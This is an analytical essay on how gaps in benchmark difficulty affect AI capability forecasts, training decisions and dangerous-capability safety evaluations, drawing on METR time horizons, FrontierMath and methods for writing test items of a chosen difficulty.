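On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". It reports time horizons alongside a new capability index called MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the main additions to the suite are tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and tasks that are more open-ended. The lengths of the new long tasks are again estimates, so the top of the scale still depends on judgements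 about how long people would need.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two that METR found in January. It also fits the estimate for Opus 4.6, because a horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown at this rate to 40 hours, about a working week, in August.

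Forty hours is well above Cotra's January median and equal to her 80th percentile, so her first forecast was too low, but not wildly. Forty hours is far below her March guess of 100 hours. The comparison is loose, because her guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the new suite includes different kinds of work.

Kinniment and colleagues also gave AI systems tasks that depend on judgement. In one, the systems designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

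Success at designing evaluations is thus at the floor, and the number of useful designs could stay at zero even as models improve a good deal. Easier versions of the task, such as finding the flaw in a weak evaluation or improving one that nearly works, would show progress sooner.

METR already had to judge one leading system with very few suitable tasks. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, which involved training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The conclusion may well be right, but one task can show that a system has improved without showing how much its general ability has increased.

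### Shorter horizons on real work

The day after METR's update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also estimated that the best systems in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

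Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most work, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. It has also found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

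A 33-fold difference is still hard to interpret. Naam estimated his METR-style figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, which adds error, particularly above 16 hours. The units may also differ. METR times people who are new to a project, and if OpenAI and Google counted the time their own experienced staff would need, the same task would be shorter on their scale. Real work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 80% of the time, and a slightly worse one would have no 80% horizon.

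The 80% horizon is disputed even on METR's own tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates it about tenfold because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. That would account for most of Naam's gap. But Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model allows for this variation, and for the strongest systems its success curves nearly match the straight-line ones. METR's alternative curves raised the 80% horizon rather than lowering it. The tenfold correction therefore looks too large for recent systems, and more of the gap probably comes from the difference between METR's tasks and company work.

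For anyone following progress, the growth rate matters more than the gap. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but double equally fast, they will reach any given length about five doublings later, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ greatly. But Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle this, but if the slower growth continues, the delay will lengthen every year.

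## What gaps cost forecasters and safety decisions

Harm from a badly spaced test is easiest to look for in forecasts, because anyone can later compare the prediction with the result. Nobody keeps a similar record of training runs that developers dropped too early, or of safety decisions that relied on an uninformative score, so the case against gaps in those two areas still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

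### FrontierMath and its tiers

The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI, collected from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A program can check the answers, and guessing rarely works because most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions.

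Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. At the launch in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems. By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20%, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, and Epoch AI began work on a harder fourth tier.

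o4-mini also led on Tier 4 in July 2025, with 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. Most leading models solved none. AI World, which reported these scores, quoted the mathematician Igor Pak as expecting some problems to fall within five or ten years and others perhaps not for fifty.

Progress was much faster than that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. Epoch AI then corrected the benchmark, and The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the revised version. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems left after the revision.

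| Period | System | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best model | Old | under 2% | |
| April to July 2025 | o4-mini | Old | about 20% | 6% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 / GPT-5 Pro | Old | 29% | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Old | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Revised | 82% | 59% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | | 98% |

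Scores on the lower tiers did provide early warning of progress on Tier 4. Tier 4 scores reached about 20% roughly seven months after scores on Tiers 1–3 did, and reached 38% with a lag of a few months. If we treat each group of problems as one large item, Tier 4 was only 0.5 to 1.2 logits harder than the rest for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, whereas the two clusters in Test A are ten logits apart. A gap below Tier 4 therefore can't have hidden years of progress.

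The tiers were an imperfect guide to difficulty, though. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted in early 2025 that OpenAI had reported almost the same score for one of its models on Tier 3 as on the whole set, while Epoch AI's tests had found a higher success rate on Tier 1.

### Broken problems that looked hard

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* examined how many problems any model had solved even once. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. But the gain shrank with each doubling of the number of runs, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

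Across all runs on file, the models together solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that rerunning these models indefinitely would solve less than 70%. It allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that these models probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

This looked like a difficulty gap because models solved some problems at least occasionally and never solved the others. Many of the unsolved problems were probably broken rather than hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, together 43% of the original 300.

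If models could not get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1–3 was therefore about 57%. By October 2025, 57% of the problems had already been solved by at least one model. The two figures match partly by luck, since some of the errors were probably too small to prevent a correct answer. In May 2026, before its review was complete, Epoch AI had put the share of problems with fatal errors at about a third. By that figure, about 10% of the benchmark was sound but still unsolved in October 2025. Either way, the number of sound problems out of reach was probably no more than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

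The corrections raised scores without any change in the models. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 32 points on Tiers 1–3 and 21 on Tier 4, although the settings may have differed between the runs. Rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between models, but they were a serious problem for judging how close AI was to solving the whole test.

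### Todd's forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

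Todd made some of his forecasts as a member of a panel that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. He joined in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the other forecasters had expected even lower scores than he did.

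The 94% is almost certainly a score on the revised version. GPT-5.4 Pro's old score on Tiers 1–3 was 61% of its revised score. At the same ratio, 94% would be about 57% on the version that existed when Todd made his forecast, which would cut his error from 62 points to 25. This rough conversion suggests that more than half of the apparent miss came from repairs to the test. The rest came from misjudging the speed of progress, since scores on the old version had passed his figure for December 2026 a year early.

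Todd gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread scores near the floor. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This is nearly true in the one-parameter model, where the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20 logits, respectively.

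A test with too few easy items makes that second mistake more likely, because most people read percentages, not logits. But the mistake can explain little of Todd's 32% forecast. GPT-5 came out the month he joined the panel and scored 25% on Epoch AI's standard settings, well above the floor, so he expected a gain of only seven points in sixteen months.

### Were forecasts worse near the floor?

If gaps in difficulty were the main reason for bad forecasts, forecasts should be worst for tests where scores start near zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* allows a rough check, using a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Where two starting scores appear below, the second includes OpenAI's o3, whose results came out around the time of the survey.

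| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which started closest to the floor. The largest miss was on Cybench, which started at 35%, where a test should be quite informative. These results don't support the idea that gaps caused the misses, but four tests are too few to prove much, and forecasters who knew about o3 did not have to forecast from the floor. Epoch AI suspects from the forecasters' comments that some assumed Cybench would stay hard without looking at the trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores.

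Revenue is a useful comparison because it has no test items and so no difficulty gaps. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters also underestimated AI before FrontierMath existed. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, recounts that they expected a score of 57% on MMLU and the result was 68%, both in the middle of the range.

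Other forecasters with access to the same benchmarks overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most of the error in these forecasts, in both directions, seems to come from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

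Missing difficulty levels may have done more harm above FrontierMath than within it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. He could not judge the size of that gap from a high FrontierMath score. Results on lesser open problems might have shown it, but the surveyed researchers had very few of those.

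### Most of the evidence from one source

Gaps do more damage when many forecasts depend on the same test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. Costa's record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers a selection of 62 systems, which he does not present as complete. Only seven have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so anyone predicting one from the other has seven data points.

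Of the 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa doesn't test for difficulty gaps, but this concentration shows how far one gap's effects can spread. METR's shortage of long tasks affects its figures for all the strongest systems. A forecaster who collects many of these figures is still, in effect, relying on one measurement programme with one set of weaknesses.

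Costa also compared seven systems on METR's old and new suites. When a horizon doubled on the old suite, it grew about 2.3-fold on the new one, with a plausible range from just over 2 to 2.6. This fits the shorter doubling times on the new suite, but seven systems are too few to measure the change well. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. Forecasters who use FrontierMath also need to rerun old models before they can join old scores to revised ones.

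In an earlier study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which new evidence would change their expectations about AI speeding up AI research. They said they would learn little if AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected that by 2027. They would learn much more from seeing AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

The best AI score on RE-Bench had passed the human baseline by the end of 2025. At the harder end, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* on InnovationEval, a new benchmark that tests whether AI can automate AI research, and gives the answer as "not yet". The forecasters most needed to see progress between these two points. METR's newer tasks, some of which take a week or longer, cover part of that range.

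### Training runs that look like failures

Developers also use benchmark scores to decide which training methods to keep, and the two tests from the section on item response theory show how a gap could mislead them.

Suppose a new training method raises a model's ability from −1 to +1, and the developer keeps only methods that add at least three points to the score. The developer would reject this method about three times in four using Test A, with its easy and hard clusters, but almost never using the evenly spaced Test B. Both tests have the same number of items and cost the same to run. If the gain were confined to the gap, as Sun and colleagues fear, Test A would show no gain.

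The risk of overlooking a good method is probably greatest in experiments on small models. Developers often try a method on a small model before paying to use it on a large one, and a benchmark written for leading systems may have very few items that a small model can solve. However, developers usually watch several benchmarks as well as the training loss, which can fall steadily while a test score stays flat. They would overlook a good method only if it looked useless on all of these measures.

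Nobody appears to have measured how often a gap in a test leads developers to abandon a run that would have done well. An abandoned run produces no later results that would reveal the mistake, and companies have little reason to publish such runs. Researchers could estimate the rate using open models such as Pythia, a family Costa mentions that comes with many saved checkpoints from training. They could apply the same stopping rule to early checkpoints using a test with a gap and a version with the gap filled, then count how often the rule rejected a run that later did well when the test had the gap.

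### Ruling out a danger

Safety testers can't ask a model to carry out a catastrophe, so they give it easier tasks that it would need to master first. If it fails these, they use the logic of Guttman's ladder to infer that it can't do the dangerous task either. Passing the easier tasks doesn't show whether it can do the dangerous one.

Suppose the dangerous task has a difficulty of 4, and the test has 30 items of difficulty 0. The one-parameter model gives these results.

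| Ability | Expected score out of 30 | Chance of success on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.6 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 15.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 26.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 29.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 29.9 | 88% |

A score of 4 out of 30 is strong evidence that the model is not dangerous, but systems of very different ability can score 30. A system of ability 3, which has a 27% chance of succeeding at the dangerous task, would get full marks nearly a quarter of the time, and a system of ability 6 would nearly always get them. Ten more items at difficulty 3 would be enough to separate the last three systems in the table, whose expected scores on the new items are 2.7, 7.3 and 9.5.

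Several evaluations in 2026 reached the uninformative end of this table, including Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns and computer security and METR's measurements of the longest time horizons. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch figures by the technology company noze, points out that the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt test can show whether the next model is better, which the original could not, but it isn't necessarily harder. The model may have learned about the old vulnerabilities in training, in which case removing them took away an unfair advantage and hardly changed the difficulty.

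Faulty items are more dangerous in a safety test than in a mathematics benchmark, because a model fails them however capable it is, and testers may take the failure as a sign that the model is safe. If a third of the items in a test of dangerous capabilities were broken, as in FrontierMath, a model that could solve every valid item would score only 67%. Restrictive test conditions also make models look less capable than they are. In November 2025, Epoch AI made FrontierMath's limit on the text a model could use ten times larger because models were increasingly exceeding it, and a model that exceeds the limit may still be able to solve the problem.

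A gap in a test could lead a developer to clear a dangerous system, though none of these cases shows that this has happened. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A developer could judge every model so far correctly and still have no test items that would show the next one approaching the threshold.

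### What developers rely on besides tests

Developers reply that they don't rely on test scores alone. They also consult experts, run trials with people and add safeguards.

Experts can judge the difficulty of a step that no model has yet managed, as Chen does with Olympiad problems, but their record on biological risk is not reassuring. In the survey of 421 forecasters, the median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. It is hardly surprising when one event with a 30% chance happens, but the same Epoch AI article mentions a more worrying study, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work.

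Trials with people measure the danger more directly than benchmarks do. OpenAI's definition of high risk included giving "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with only basic training, which researchers can test by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. Such trials can also have gaps. If hardly anyone in either group finishes the task, researchers can't tell whether the model helped unless they also score the intermediate steps. A trial also takes much longer than a benchmark run, and developers may release a stronger model before the results are in.

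Safeguards are the best part of the reply, because a developer can use them without knowing exactly how capable the model is. If a test can't rule out a danger, the developer can assume the danger is real and restrict the model's answers on that subject. Users then lose some legitimate help and the developer loses some sales, but the gap need not make anyone less safe. This works only if the safeguards are strong enough for the model's true ability, which the test can no longer measure. For example, a filter may stop a beginner using a slightly helpful model but fail to stop an expert using a very helpful one.

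Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark makers invest too little in good items because most of the benefit goes to others. This may apply particularly to items just below a danger threshold, which would be expensive to write and would need to stay secret. A company that paid for them might also learn that it has to delay its own product.

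## Writing test items of a chosen difficulty

Nobody knows exactly how hard a new item is until test-takers have tried it. To fill a gap, a test-maker therefore has to write an item for a target difficulty and then check how hard it turned out to be. Designers skip the first step when they simply keep whatever items current models fail.

### Keeping only what models fail

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions written by subject experts. They tried each submission on the best language models of the time and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers and then the organisers checked the remaining questions.

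A filter like this removes most of the items that would have shown the next improvement. If five models of equal ability each try an item once, and the designer keeps it only if all five fail, then under the one-parameter model the filter keeps 3% of the items at the models' own level, 21% of those one logit harder, 53% of those two logits harder and 97% of those five logits harder. If the designer adds the remaining items to an older set that every model solves, the combined test has a gap just above the models' current ability.

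The filter also favours faulty items. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) warns that ambiguous or badly written questions can appear hard only for machines, so it gives lower scores to questions on which human experts disagree.

Some multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam seem to have this problem. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports that all 29 models tested failed 85 of 513 items. If the models had guessed at random among five options, they would all have missed only about one item in 650, so chance can't explain the result. Either these questions mislead models or their answer keys are wrong. The other 428 items gave the most information about middling models and much less about the strongest ones, so even a strict filter didn't produce a test suited to the best models of 2026.

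*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 items with a much wider spread of difficulty. The problems need only ordinary knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. In one, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

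GIM's items range in difficulty from −8.8 to 14.9, and 90% lie between −3.3 and 10.3. The best AI system has an ability of 1.63 and gets full marks on about 39% of the items. GIM can therefore measure both weak and strong systems, and it has many hard items left for even stronger ones.

The top of this range is less certain than it looks, because the abilities of all the systems tested are within about three logits of one another. GIM gives partial credit, and an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system should get half marks. If systems of ability 0 average 12% on an item, its difficulty is about 2 when its discrimination is 1, but about 10 when its discrimination is 0.2. A difficulty of 10 may therefore mean that better systems score hardly any higher on the item, rather than that the item requires enormous ability.

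Writing and checking each GIM item took about 11 hours of expert time, or roughly 9,000 hours in all.

### Rewriting items towards a target

Rewriting an existing item takes less work. Sun and colleagues, who found the gaps in the AIME, also wrote a program called BenchFill to fill them. For each gap, it works as follows.

1. Set the target at the midpoint of the gap and collect the existing items closest to it in difficulty.
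2. Give a language model four of these as parents, along with up to 16 nearby items and their difficulties for reference. The model writes four variants of each parent.
3. Have a second model, GPT-5.4, check the answer to each variant and discard the faulty ones.
4. Run the 12 models from the original survey on each remaining variant. Their abilities are already known, so their results place the variant on the existing scale.
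5. Add the variants to the collection and repeat, until one is within 0.01 of the target or eight rounds have passed.

At least three human experts then check the chosen item.

One parent, from the 2025 AIME, has a difficulty of 0.750. Two perpendicular diameters and 25 line segments divide a disk, with each segment joining random points on the edge in different quadrants, and the solver must find the expected number of regions. For a target difficulty of 0.671, BenchFill produced an item at 0.674 with one diameter and eight chords, each joining random points on opposite halves of the circle. Two of these chords cross with probability 1/2, by symmetry. The expected number of regions is one for the whole disk, plus nine for the lines, plus eight for the crossings with the diameter, plus 14 for the crossings between chords, which makes 32. In the original, two segments cross with probability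 17/36, which takes several cases to work out.

Sun and colleagues added three items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 32.7% on average. A baseline that wrote the same number of variants from randomly chosen parents, without feedback, reduced it by 17.5%. Even perfect placement would have reduced it by only 35.1%, because once the widest gaps are halved, other gaps take their place among the three largest. Sun and colleagues also released larger versions of four competition benchmarks. AMC 2023 grew from 40 items to 80, and the AIME papers for 2024, 2025 and 2026 grew from 30 items each to 50, 52 and 53.

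The measured difficulties of the chosen items were within 0.005 of their targets on average. The true distance is probably larger, because BenchFill picks the best of up to 128 variants using the same noisy measurements it reports. On benchmarks where the 12 models make only four attempts each, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly 0.05 if the scale spans ten logits. An error of that size matters little for a wide gap, where an item anywhere near the middle helps. The method also needs a lot of computing, since each AIME variant takes 384 attempts and filling one gap can take 128 variants, or about 49,000 attempts.

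To test whether the new items are useful, Sun and colleagues trained three models, one for each AIME paper, to improve around a gap in difficulty. With 32 attempts per item before and after training, the original 30 items showed no statistically significant gain for any model. Adding a single BenchFill item made the gain detectable every time, while adding a baseline item never did.

Based on the averages, the models' success rates on the three new items rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, while their total gains on the 30 old items were tiny. The models seem to have learned a particular type of problem without becoming much better at mathematics overall. The experiment therefore confirms that a gap in a test's difficulty levels can hide a gain from narrow training, but it doesn't show that ordinary progress between general-purpose systems is that narrow.

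Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a milder version of the same effect. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, where models sometimes did worse than before training.

### Asking experts for a level

Experts can write new items instead of rewriting existing ones, and can aim well above the level of any current model. When commissioning FrontierMath, Epoch AI described the kind of person who should find each problem hard. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by a contributor, describes a request for problems that a professional mathematician would work on or would give to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student.

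Such a description specifies difficulty only loosely. Two mathematicians may have very different students in mind, and neither can easily predict how an AI system will do. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls a feeling at the launch that the first three tiers would be safe for years and that machines would not score above 5%, but they passed 5% within months. The tiers came out in the intended order of difficulty, but Tier 4 was only about one logit harder than the others for the leading models. Commissioning by tier is therefore a good way to add harder items to a test, but a poor way to fill a particular gap unless the designer orders more problems than needed and measures their difficulty afterwards.

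### Sub-questions

A very hard item often contains easier ones. ZeroBench, a set of extremely difficult questions about images, includes sub-questions that cover steps of the main ones. If a question has four independent steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 20% to 40%, its score on the sub-questions doubles, but its success rate on the whole question rises only from 0.16% to 2.6%.

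Splitting research questions into parts can also record partial progress on them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI system attempted 353 formal statements of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some statements covered only one part or a variant of a problem. The system settled nine statements belonging to seven problems, but clearly resolved only four of those problems. For one problem, it settled two of three parts, which a score based on whole problems would have missed. But counting the nine statements as nine solved problems would have overestimated the system.

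A more serious weakness is that sub-questions can give away how to solve the problem. On problem 1 of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, for example, a sub-question asking for a proof that one line must run along a side of the triangle would reveal the main idea. Testers can prevent this by asking the main question in a separate session. Even then, the sub-question score doesn't measure the skill of finding the steps, so a model could answer every sub-question and still have no chance of solving the whole problem.

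### Hints

Test writers can vary the difficulty of a question by changing how many hints they give with it. *Graders should cheat* (2025) used problems that two Gemini models solved less than 10% of the time. A language model split each known solution into three hints that did not reveal the final answer. Models' scores differed reliably only after they received one or two hints.

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) grades hints by content, from the core concept up to specific theorems or formulas. It treats the lowest level at which a model succeeds as the minimum help the model needs. This gives the tester a result even on an item the model never solves unaided.

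Hints have to come from an existing solution. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reveals part of a worked solution to problems from the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, after a model has removed the final answer to prevent copying. It gets the solutions by sampling a leading model until ten are correct. This works only for problems the model can already solve, so a person has to supply the solutions to harder ones.

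Giving a model more help doesn't always make an item easier. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model longer and longer portions of a worked solution and found that, on 68% to 75% of problems, success with one portion didn't guarantee success with the next. Some of this may be chance, but extra steps can also distract a model, and a single key step may matter more than all the rest.

Hints also vary in how much they help. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) removed the hints that human authors had supplied with 40 puzzles, and scores fell by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The drops were 23.5 and 26.3 points on puzzles with two or more hints, but scores changed by less than five points on puzzles with only one. The number of hints is therefore a poor measure of distance along a difficulty scale.

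Models also differ in how well they use hints. In *Graders should cheat*, GPT-4o did relatively well on the harder problems, while Gemini models gained more from hints. Models may therefore rank differently on hinted items than on the originals, even if the hints put every item at the right difficulty.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

Test writers can make some puzzles harder by changing a number. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates logic puzzles about a row of houses, in which the solver uses clues to work out each occupant's name, favourite drink and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes, 13,824 for four houses and three attributes, and about 10^17 for six of each.

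The program that generates the puzzles starts from a random solution and lists clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, as long as a solver confirms that only one solution fits the remaining clues. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 at each of 25 sizes.

In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B solved 22.5% of ZebraLogic's medium-sized puzzles, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17% of the largest. Those models are out of date, but the results show how a range of puzzle sizes can separate both weak and strong systems. In Sun and colleagues' survey, ZebraLogic's largest gap between difficulty levels was 0.027 of the scale, smaller than that of any other benchmark.

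A designer can also make items too hard for the best system with little effort. A puzzle with eight houses and eight attributes has about 10^37 possible grids, yet a computer can still generate it and supply the answer. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because some large puzzles need only straightforward deduction. Lin and colleagues therefore also count how often a standard solver hits a contradiction and has to backtrack.

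Large puzzles can become little harder than small ones if a system finds a general method. For example, a system that can run code may give every puzzle to a solver. These puzzles also test a narrow skill. They can fill a gap in a logic test, but adding them to a test of mathematical research or software engineering would only make its difficulty distribution look better.

### Open research problems

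Unsolved problems could supply the hardest items on a test. Epoch AI launched a set of 14 in January 2026 and had expanded it to 50 by the end of July. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving each problem. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. If reliable, they would extend METR's scale of human working time into research, but the mathematicians generally stressed that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise".

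The set's official tiers don't measure difficulty either. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", based on how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. An important problem may turn out to have a short solution that everyone missed.

Open problems also make an unstable scale of difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems can't be solved as posed, because some ask for an object that may not exist. When anyone solves a problem, the answer becomes public and Epoch AI retires the item, so it doesn't report percentage scores. According to its change log, Epoch AI has also removed several problems because the checking program was unreliable or a solution would not have been important enough.

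The events of 2026 showed that reputation is a poor predictor of what AI can solve. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted those resolved since May: five of the top ten, four of the next 20, 23 of the next 70 and 63 of the next 200. If fame measured difficulty for AI, the share resolved should have been lowest among the top ten, but it was highest there. The Riemann hypothesis, which almost any ranking by reputation would have placed in the hardest group, was resolved in November, before most of the problems on the list.

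Recent tests of research mathematics also have a gap in difficulty. First Proof (2026), a project run with expert reviewers, tested AI systems in October on ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 open problems, which Bloom chose from 652 for their apparent difficulty and interest. GPT-6 Astra solved two of these (3%), and four other models solved none. If we treat each set as one item, their difficulties differ by about 4.3 logits for this model.

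Part of that distance comes from the rules. *FrontierMath Erdős* accepts only proofs written in the formal language Lean, and a model with the right argument may fail to formalise it. The choice of problems also contributes, because Bloom usually took the hardest version of a problem when several were possible.

The easier versions and the 584 problems he left out could fill the gaps in difficulty. Bloom had earlier objected to using the whole collection as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty. A test with items at every level needs that variety, but someone has to measure how hard each problem is. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection, combines 90 open problems with 110 that have recent solutions. It sorts the open ones into "pilot", "core" and "stretch", but states that these labels are not estimates of difficulty.

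Large-scale runs could measure how difficult problems are. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, of which it classed 63% as full solutions. Running weaker and stronger models on the same list would show which problems weaker models can solve and which only stronger models can. Testers would have to use models without access to the published solutions.

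### Is an item that is hard for people hard for models?

Expert tiers and time estimates both assume that people and models find roughly the same things difficult. The best evidence against this comes from Kordi and colleagues, who estimated the difficulty of items in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They compared these estimates with measures based on people or on the text, including school grade, experts' ratings, question and answer length, and the number of reasoning steps.

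Most of the correlations with difficulty were weak, and some were negative. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither measure worked consistently, since the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08 on MATH and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

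The model-based estimates predicted difficulty better. When Kordi and colleagues tested a newer family of models that they had not used to make the estimates, its success rate fell steadily from the easiest group of items to the hardest.

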